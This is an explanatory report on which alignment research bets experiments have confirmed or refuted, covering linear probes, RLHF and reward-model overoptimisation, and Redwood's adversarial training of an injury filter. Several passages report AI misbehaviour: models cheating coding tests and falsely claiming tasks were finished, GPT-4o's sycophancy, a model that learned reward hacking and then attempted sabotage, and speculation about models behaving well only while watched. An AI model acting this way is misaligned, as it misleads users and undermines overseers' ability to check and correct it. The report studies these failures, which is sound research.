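# Alignment research bets that experiments have confirmed or refuted

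## What counts as a bet, a test and a verdict

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) traces alignment as a distinct research agenda to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writings of 2011 and 2014. Much of the early work was theoretical, but by the 2020s a large part of it was experimental. Researchers take an existing model, propose a way to make it more honest or easier to inspect, and measure whether the proposal works. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more regardless of what people use them for, continues alongside alignment research, often in the same companies.

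Several directions in alignment research have rested on claims specific enough for experiments to refute. People have spent years on the idea that human ratings could turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, or that two models arguing against each other would help a weaker judge find the truth. Experiments on existing models have since given fairly clear evidence for some of these claims and against others.

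Those answers bear on a wider dispute about whether progress in alignment is harder to verify than progress in capabilities. Many alignment researchers think it is, a claim called the verifiability asymmetry in this report. Settled bets look like evidence against it, but they may just be the easy cases, which experiments could settle because little about them was hidden.

### Reading and testing a model

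A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets by trial and error. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After enough rounds the model is good at the task, but nobody really knows how or why, as Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stresses in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose code contains no rule about controlling the centre of the board, only a vast set of connection strengths.

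Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which developers choose to bring out some behaviour, such as answering questions instead of continuing them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs rather than learning from answers the developers supply. A person or a program scores these outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour the developers did not intend.

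As the network turns input text into output probabilities, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and in current models *d* is in the thousands. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text or the behaviour varies. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. For deception, this means averaging the activations over deceptive answers and subtracting their average over honest answers, a method that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes in a comparison of lie detectors.

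A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. Write *h* for the activations at one point in the model. The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, plus a single offset *b*, and it outputs

p = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term wᵀh is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ maps the total, wᵀh + b, to a number *p* between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the property is present. In a toy model with two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 gives a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* is about 0.82. Training finds the *w* and *b* that make *p* high on examples with the property and low on examples without it. The vector *w* is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations extend along it.

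Probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares them to thermometers because they take readings in many places at once without changing the model. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, probes on the raw input misclassified 99% of images. The error rate fell at almost every block, reaching 31% at the last of the network's sixteen blocks, so the information needed to identify an image became easier to extract. This result shows that the information is available, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it.

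*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind, ten years on, uses probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The simplest version averages wᵀh over all the tokens of a message and flags the message when the resulting probability passes a threshold. This adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas using a second language model of similar ability as a monitor could double the computation.

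Such a probe's accuracy on the examples it learned from is poor evidence that it works. Alain and Bengio point out that very large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, and a probe with too many inputs might do the same, which would make its readings meaningless. The remedy is to test the probe on held-out data, examples that researchers set aside before training and use only for measuring. Even these results can mislead, because someone who tries fifty variants and reports whichever does best on the held-out examples has partly selected for luck. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, guard against this by choosing among methods on one set of examples and reporting the winner's score on another.

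Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they rarely test for distribution shift, a systematic difference between the cases a method learned from and the cases it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which any commercial chatbot will receive. To avoid training on long prompts, which raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results, they designed new kinds of probe for long inputs. They tested these on data chosen to differ from everything used in training.

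A new method's score is good only if it beats the baseline, which is the simplest existing method for the task. A detector that is right 90% of the time fails this test if a keyword search is right 95% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues surveyed earlier successes of one popular technique and found that researchers had chosen their baselines with quite uneven rigour.

### Bets and verdicts

In this report, a bet is a research direction that people pursue on the basis of a claim that could turn out to be false. Someone must have stated the claim before the test, it must be possible for a result to contradict it, and people must be doing research that they would abandon if they knew the claim was false. "Understanding neural networks will help with safety" is not a bet, because no experiment could contradict it. A striking discovery that nobody predicted is not a bet either, nor is a guess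 that nobody acted on, such as one in the last paragraph of a paper.

Kantamneni and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoders has all three marks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that people can understand these features, even though they can't understand the raw activations. By early 2025, much work already depended on the method, including new training procedures, public collections of trained dictionaries, and benchmarks. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if the features really are the concepts a model uses, probes built on them should do better than ordinary probes in difficult conditions, such as when there are very few training examples or some labels are wrong. They defined failure as no consistent gain over standard methods that use the raw activations.

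A hypothesis that first appears in the same paper as its test may have been formed after the results were known, since papers state the hypothesis first either way. In this case, other groups had already published encouraging results for such probes, so the claim was in print before the test. For most bets, earlier publication is the best available evidence that the claim came before the test, because alignment researchers seldom register their predictions in advance.

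A verdict is a result that settles the stated claim, and a single paper is not enough for one. A separate group must also have replicated the result. The only exception is a refutation that the claim's proposers have accepted, which counts without replication because they have the least reason to accept it.

That is a demanding standard for this field. Navaie went through ten alignment papers with a checklist and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its central claim. This was a small pilot with one reader, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Even at the top of that range, most papers would cite no outside check. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations at some length.

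A claim can receive one of three verdicts: confirmed, refuted or narrowed. It is confirmed when it has passed tests that it could well have failed, without being made narrower than its proposers stated it. It is refuted when it fails such a test and no version that its proposers would recognise as their idea survives. It is narrowed when it fails as stated but a weaker version passes. The field has no agreed vocabulary for this, so these three labels, like "bet" and "verdict", are coined here to compare quite different experiments. Navaie, following the philosopher Karl Popper, treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and a claim confirmed by such tests could still fail a later one.

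Much depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a team claims that a linear probe can recognise requests for help with fraud in any language. They train it on English messages and test it on a thousand new messages in English and a thousand in Swahili, where half of each set asks for help with fraud. The probe sorts 97% of the English messages correctly, compared with 82% for a baseline that uses a list of suspicious English words. It sorts only 61% of the Swahili messages correctly, and random guessing would get 50%.

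The claim about any language is false, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the same experiment supports a weaker claim, that in English the probe recognises such requests better than a word list does. If another group gets similar figures, the bet counts as narrowed. If the word list had also reached 97%, the weaker claim would have failed too, even with the probe just as accurate, because a word list could do the same job without anyone looking at activations. It would then be fair to call the bet refuted.

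Neither version of the experiment tests whether the probe would catch a fraudster who knows about it and words the request to evade it. This matters because Kramár and colleagues report that their own improvements did little against attackers who adapt, even though the probes were good enough for Google to deploy. A verdict applies only to the models, data and kind of pressure in the experiment, and has to be stated with those limits.

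### Why alignment might be harder to verify

The alignment researcher Leo Gao argues that it would be easier to verify that a system is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, than to verify that it is aligned. People could test its capability by asking it to make a trillion dollars. It might cheat, say by hacking the bank or fooling the person who checks the balance, but cheating on that scale would also take enormous ability. Alignment has no such test, because people would have to tell whether the system is deceiving them, and that becomes harder as the system becomes more capable.

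Gao thinks this matters most if AI systems come to build their own successors. Eventually a model would be able to build the next one but not align it, because it could check its progress only on building. His argument assumes that very capable AI is close, which he thinks is probably false.

Gao also concedes that capabilities are not so easy to measure either, a point people usually leave out when they repeat the argument. Developers tune their models to benchmarks until the scores mean little, and when a model solves every doctoral-level test, hardly anyone concludes that it works at the level of a doctoral researcher. The trillion-dollar test is decisive for a system of overwhelming ability, but the gap in verifiability between capabilities and alignment may be much smaller when the comparison is between this year's model and last year's. The experiments on record all concern such ordinary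 models. Gao sees a possible way out in a requirement that is stricter than alignment, and so harder to meet, but as easy to check as a bank balance, though nobody has found one yet.

Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety. Engineers crash cars in tests, which gives them a fair idea of what a real crash would do, and if they miss a problem, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. He thinks most AI research works this way too, including some safety research. For example, testing for offensive language is straightforward. But he gives four reasons why apparent success against more serious dangers can mislead.

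The Lance Armstrong problem is that behaving well and appearing to behave well look alike. It is named after the cyclist who seemed clean for years while running an elaborate doping programme. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest, but it may instead have become better at deception or at working out when it would get caught.

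The King Lear problem is that an AI system might behave well during a test but continue to do so only as long as people have the power to shut it down. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and showed their contempt once he had given it away. Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen engines that switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on real roads and by understanding the device responsible. Neither method would be easy to apply to an AI system, because nobody should give it a real chance to take power just to see what it does, and its inner workings are mostly opaque.

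His lab mice problem is that the systems researchers can study lack the abilities that would make them dangerous, so the work is like developing human medicine by studying only mice. This is now the most dated of his reasons. When Karnofsky wrote, he could say that few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own figures for recent models. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Current models therefore show some of the behavior that researchers worry about, but it is still unclear whether it has the same causes as it would in dangerous systems.

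The final problem, called first contact, is that systems far beyond human ability might reason in concepts people can't follow, or rearrange their internals so that attempts to read them give misleading results. Methods that worked on human-like systems could then fail without anyone noticing.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the asymmetry in terms of everyday research. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to measure whether a model in real use takes actions that nobody intended, but it cannot safely arrange for the serious cases to happen. So it measures stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately made misaligned, and probes, and then somebody has to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when experts can verify success and agree on it, and fuzzy when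 it has no clear criteria. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement also errs systematically, and "fuzzy task" will mean that kind from here on. Measuring a lie-detecting probe's accuracy on held-out data is a crisp task, but judging what that accuracy implies about the honesty of next year's model is a fuzzy one, and a paper can get the first right and the second badly wrong.

One proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but no finite number of refusals can show that it will never help with a bioweapon, because the possible requests are effectively endless. Navaie concludes that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, since a claim of safety has to rule out exactly those cases.

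If the asymmetry is real, clear verdicts on alignment bets should be most common where someone can check the answer, as with claims about what present models observably do that give a number to compare against a baseline. Experiments should refute claims that a safeguard holds in general much more often than they confirm them. Long disputes should be more about what a measurement represents than whether it was right. Verdicts should become rarer as the work under examination gets too hard for people to check.

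Settled bets therefore need not trouble people who hold this view. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defends a version of it, arguing that the misaligned behaviour researchers have met so far in production models is the easy version of the problem, because people could readily verify that those models were misaligned. That may well be right. But anyone can call a question easy once an experiment has answered it, and a claim that fits every possible verdict would itself fail the test for a bet.

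It helps to decide in advance what would count against the asymmetry. One such result would be an experiment that settles a question people could not check directly at the time, and whose answer holds up when a better check becomes available. Another would be a finding that claims about capabilities, when put to equally severe tests, take just as long to settle and leave as much room for argument about how to interpret the numbers.

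## Training on human preferences to make usable assistants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, using thousands of comparisons in which a person picks the better of two outputs. The bet was that these comparisons are enough to teach behaviour that nobody can specify by hand, and that a method first shown on simulated robots and video games would also work on large language models.

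Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score that is high exactly when it has done this well, and a rough score often produces behaviour that earns points but isn't what anyone wanted. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour, as they can with a scrambled egg, even if they can't demonstrate it. Non-experts had to be able to use the method on large problems without spending much time.

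Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and people don't have time to rate all of it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A first attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up, so the bet could well have failed. Christiano also expected a worse problem later, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions. He wanted to get the basic method working so that research on that problem could begin, but did not claim that the method would solve it.

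The 2017 solution was to train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices, and to use its predictions for nearly all the scoring. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and in Q*bert the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

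In one variant of the experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. The agent was optimizing a reward model that had learned only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people have to keep supplying comparisons as the agent changes.

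### From a comparison to a trained model

Later work usually takes InstructGPT as its template for training language models on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI from the company's GPT-3 model and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons and takes much less work than judging each pair separately.

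The reward model is itself a language model, altered to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. For each pair, write y₁ for the answer the person preferred and y₂ for the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the same function that turns a linear probe's total into a probability. Here it turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

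*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, includes a post in which a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before cycling to the beach on his first ever date. One model's summary mentions that it is his first date, and another's leaves this out. Suppose the reward model scores the first summary 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(0.8), about 0.69. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the rater picks the other one, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training changes the scores much more.

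The last step is reinforcement learning on new prompts. The reward for an answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers the model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

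If β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as probable as before gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.7. An odder answer that scores 2.2 but has become 1,000 times as probable gets a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.51, so the training favours the first answer despite its lower score. The penalty keeps the model's output near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call an alignment tax.

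### Three tests on language models

Stiennon and colleagues chose summaries because the usual automatic measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, tracks quality badly. They collected 64,832 comparisons and asked people whether they preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. (The parameters are the model's weights.)

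The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which could explain the result if raters prefer length. Correcting for this lowered the scores by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for a baseline, so the experiment did not test whether spending the money on demonstrations would have worked as well.

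Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for, producing InstructGPT. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. In 73% of comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations.

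To test whether InstructGPT pleased only the 40 people whose choices it was trained on, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a million billion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

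A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported similar success at Anthropic, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers left out training on human-written demonstrations, which makes their work a better test of whether comparisons are enough. Small models did much worse on standard tests after the training (an "alignment tax"), but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on most of them. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not carry over to real tasks.

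Anthropic's project was partly a replication, but two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had also worked on the 2017 experiments. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* does not count Anthropic as independent evidence about the method's importance, because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. That objection hardly affects the verdict now, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistician's perspective, describes the reward-model pipeline as the standard framework for aligning large language models.

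### Commercial use as a test

In InstructGPT's evaluation, raters judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted, whereas commercial users judge answers to their own questions. Commercial users also bring requests that no researcher chose, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and can leave if they dislike the result. OpenAI's ChatGPT, trained with RLHF and released in November 2022, plainly passed the test of commercial use on a scale that no laboratory could arrange.

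It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to RLHF, because there was no control group. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano himself guesses that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by imitation on good dialogues. He gives more weight to the chat format, easy public access, and how few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were. One commenter disagrees and points to Sydney, the Bing chatbot Microsoft released soon after ChatGPT, whose behaviour he calls economically unviable. He takes Sydney to show what imitation alone produces, but his account of how Microsoft trained it relies on another commenter's guess.

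The original claim was only that human comparisons are enough to train behaviour that people can recognise. Experiments have confirmed this, on systems far larger than the ones first used, and the claim did not have to be narrowed because it was limited from the start. They have not settled whether demonstrations of equal cost would have worked as well.

### Too much optimisation against the reward model

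A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against an early reward model for summarisation, human raters judged that the summaries improved and then got worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

Measuring the whole curve with people would have been very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and checked what the gold model made of the results. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score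 *G* followed

G = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
G = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the score from the smaller reward model goes on rising.

With the made-up values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises *d* to about 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 1.16. In the real experiment, Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, so their test up to *n* = 60,000 checked a prediction made in advance.

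Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given amount of drift. It acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, so a developer still can't use the size of a dataset to calculate where the gold score will peak.

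Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind. That study used GPT-4's judgements as the "true" score, so the score was a substitute for human judgement, as the gold model's was.

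### When people prefer the wrong answer

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition. But people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them, and then even a perfect model of their preferences will train the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

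OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

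Before the release, the new version scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had built a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the scores and user feedback. This is a problem for a method that measures success by whether people like the result. Still, people could see the failure once they looked, and OpenAI recognised it within two days of the full release.

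Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking concerns a failure that ordinary conversation would not reveal. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the task. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as attempting sabotage.

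The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. A developer who looked only at the chat tests would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the model. RLHF on a wider range of prompts worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against training on narrow prompts than against training on preference comparisons. A further caveat is that the researchers had deliberately given the model the knowledge of how to cheat.

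### Evidence about alignment or about usefulness

Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT as alignment research that has been tested with customers. Turning a text predictor into an assistant that does what its user wants is alignment in a plain sense, and it lets researchers find out what works. Ouyang and colleagues concede, however, that work on current models does not address the problems specific to systems beyond human ability.

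Yet their raters mostly measured how much they liked the answers. The main comparison, in which a small model beats one more than a hundred times its size, would equally support a claim that InstructGPT is a more useful product. The researchers say they can't measure honesty directly, because that would mean comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, which nobody can read off, so they checked whether the answers were true instead. They also say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm. When they asked it to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

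Bai and colleagues collected one set of human comparisons for helpfulness and another in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, and language models trained only to be helpful were far easier to talk into causing harm. Training on both sets produced a model that was helpful and much less harmful. RLHF can therefore teach a model to avoid harm as well as to be useful, but the comparisons have to cover both, because training for usefulness alone does not make a model safe.

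Some critics go further and argue that RLHF does harm, because it hides the symptoms of misalignment and makes AI more profitable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano responds to the first point that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it helps them create realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers. On the second point, he guesses that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while his main opponent in the comments guesses eight to sixteen weeks. There is little evidence for either figure. But Christiano also says that progress in RLHF is not automatically progress in alignment, and that work on it has to be justified by an important failure that it addresses.

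The evidence seems to show that RLHF makes models do what people want in situations where people can judge the result, which is a real part of alignment. It doesn't show what the same models do when nobody can judge. The result for this bet was so clear because people's approval was both the goal and the measurement, which isn't the case for claims about hidden behaviour.

### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is still used, but it is now one of several training stages, and some developers skip it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says that preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly". It also says that for reasoning and agentic work, developers often skip this stage and go straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its project made the same choice because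 a program could check the answer to every prompt, so training a reward model would only have added noise.

Developers still usually rely on learned preferences where no program can check the answer, as with tone or the quality of an explanation, but they collect fewer of the judgements anew from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, says developers treat RLHF as a continuing process and keep revising the comparisons and the reward model. It lists judgements by another AI model as a substitute for human ones that scales well but may pass on that model's biases.

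The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage without human comparisons. It takes its prompts from the dataset that grew out of Bai and colleagues' work, but ignores the human choices recorded there and gets every score from a publicly available reward model. It also penalizes length. Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that their reward model was biased toward long summaries.

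## Adversarial training to make refusals robust

RLHF improves a model's answers to typical prompts. Good average performance is weak evidence about how the model handles rare prompts, and people deliberately search for some of those. For example, developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who wants that help can keep trying new wordings until one works. An input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

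In adversarial training, developers find inputs on which a model fails, train it to handle them correctly, then attack the new model and repeat. The bet was that after enough rounds, even a determined adversary would rarely find a failure. Anthropic was already doing a mild version of this when it paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and used their comparisons of the model's answers in RLHF.

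### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the average loss over a set of examples. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst variant an adversary can find, and its usual objective is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, and A(x) is the set of inputs the adversary may use in place of *x*. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. The adversary tries to maximize the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that maximum loss.

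Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.1 on a message as written and 3.0 on the worst rewording of it. Training on the original message would correct almost nothing, so adversarial training searches for the worst rewording and trains on that instead. If the search finds only a milder one with a loss of 0.8, training corrects the milder one and may leave the loss on the worst one at 3.0. How well the method works therefore depends on how well the search finds the worst rewordings.

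Most early work on adversarial training was on image classifiers, where researchers usually limited the adversary to tiny changes in the pixels. An adversary attacking a language model can write anything, and a person often has to judge whether the model has failed.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, worked on this harder version for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they examine it. A developer might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in use. Adversarial training would use those checks on the inputs most likely to cause trouble. If the attacks covered every kind of catastrophic input, the model would learn to avoid catastrophes before deployment.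 Redwood also hoped that later versions of the method could deal with a deceptive model, one that behaves well until some unusual situation arises, because an adversary could try to create that situation first.

### Redwood's injury filter

The researchers used physical injury in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. Most people recognise an injury easily, but no simple rule defines one. The system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. One language model proposed sentences, and a much smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely each was to introduce an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold, so it failed when the classifier scored an injurious sentence too low to be discarded.

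The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled. They then added adversarial snippets in three rounds. The first round added 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand to fool the classifier. The second added 12,514 that GPT-3 produced by paraphrasing those, and the third added 4,904 that contractors wrote with an editing tool that helped them find wording the classifier would miss. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so every classifier was trained on the same number of snippets.

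The researchers set the classifier's threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the researchers wanted to be confident that raters would prefer the filtered ones at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. They used a threshold of about 0.002, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave at least a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. The system discarded more than half of all proposed sentences, but raters chose the filtered ones about 49% of the time.

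A story can continue in many ways, so another sentence will usually do. This is much less true when a customer asks a chatbot a specific question. Ziegler and colleagues say such strict thresholds still need to be tested on open-ended tasks in general.

Adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary inputs. About 2.4% of the unfiltered continuations contained an injury. Redwood estimated that filtering with the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, reduced this to 0.003% at a very strict threshold. The estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%, but the error bars were too wide to show a difference. On a fresh test set containing 2,447 injurious snippets, each of the four classifiers missed two or three.

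Adversarial training helped against people who were looking for failures. With the editing tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The comparison without the tool was a smaller experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 1.5 to 3.5 times.

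Redwood estimated that finding one failure in the baseline through random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences that the story-writing model would hardly ever propose. Still, a failure rate of one in 30,000 gave little protection against someone deliberately looking for failures.

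### An overstated result

According to the abstract on the conference's website, adversarial training tripled the time needed to find failures without the tool. The paper and its current abstract report that the time doubled. The larger figure was probably an earlier estimate, since the experiment without the tool was added late and the final confidence interval includes a threefold increase.

In Redwood's public correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said that the tone of the first blog post about the project had been too positive and had given a misleading impression. The original aim was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and he wrote that the project "fell well short of that target".

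Some of the remaining failures were obvious. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to pass.

A commenter under the post found that GPT-3 classified this example correctly if it first went through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because his team had found the failure by attacking a different model. The relevant test for GPT-3 is how easily someone could find failures by attacking it directly. The same objection applies to any defence whose developers test it on a fixed list of old attacks.

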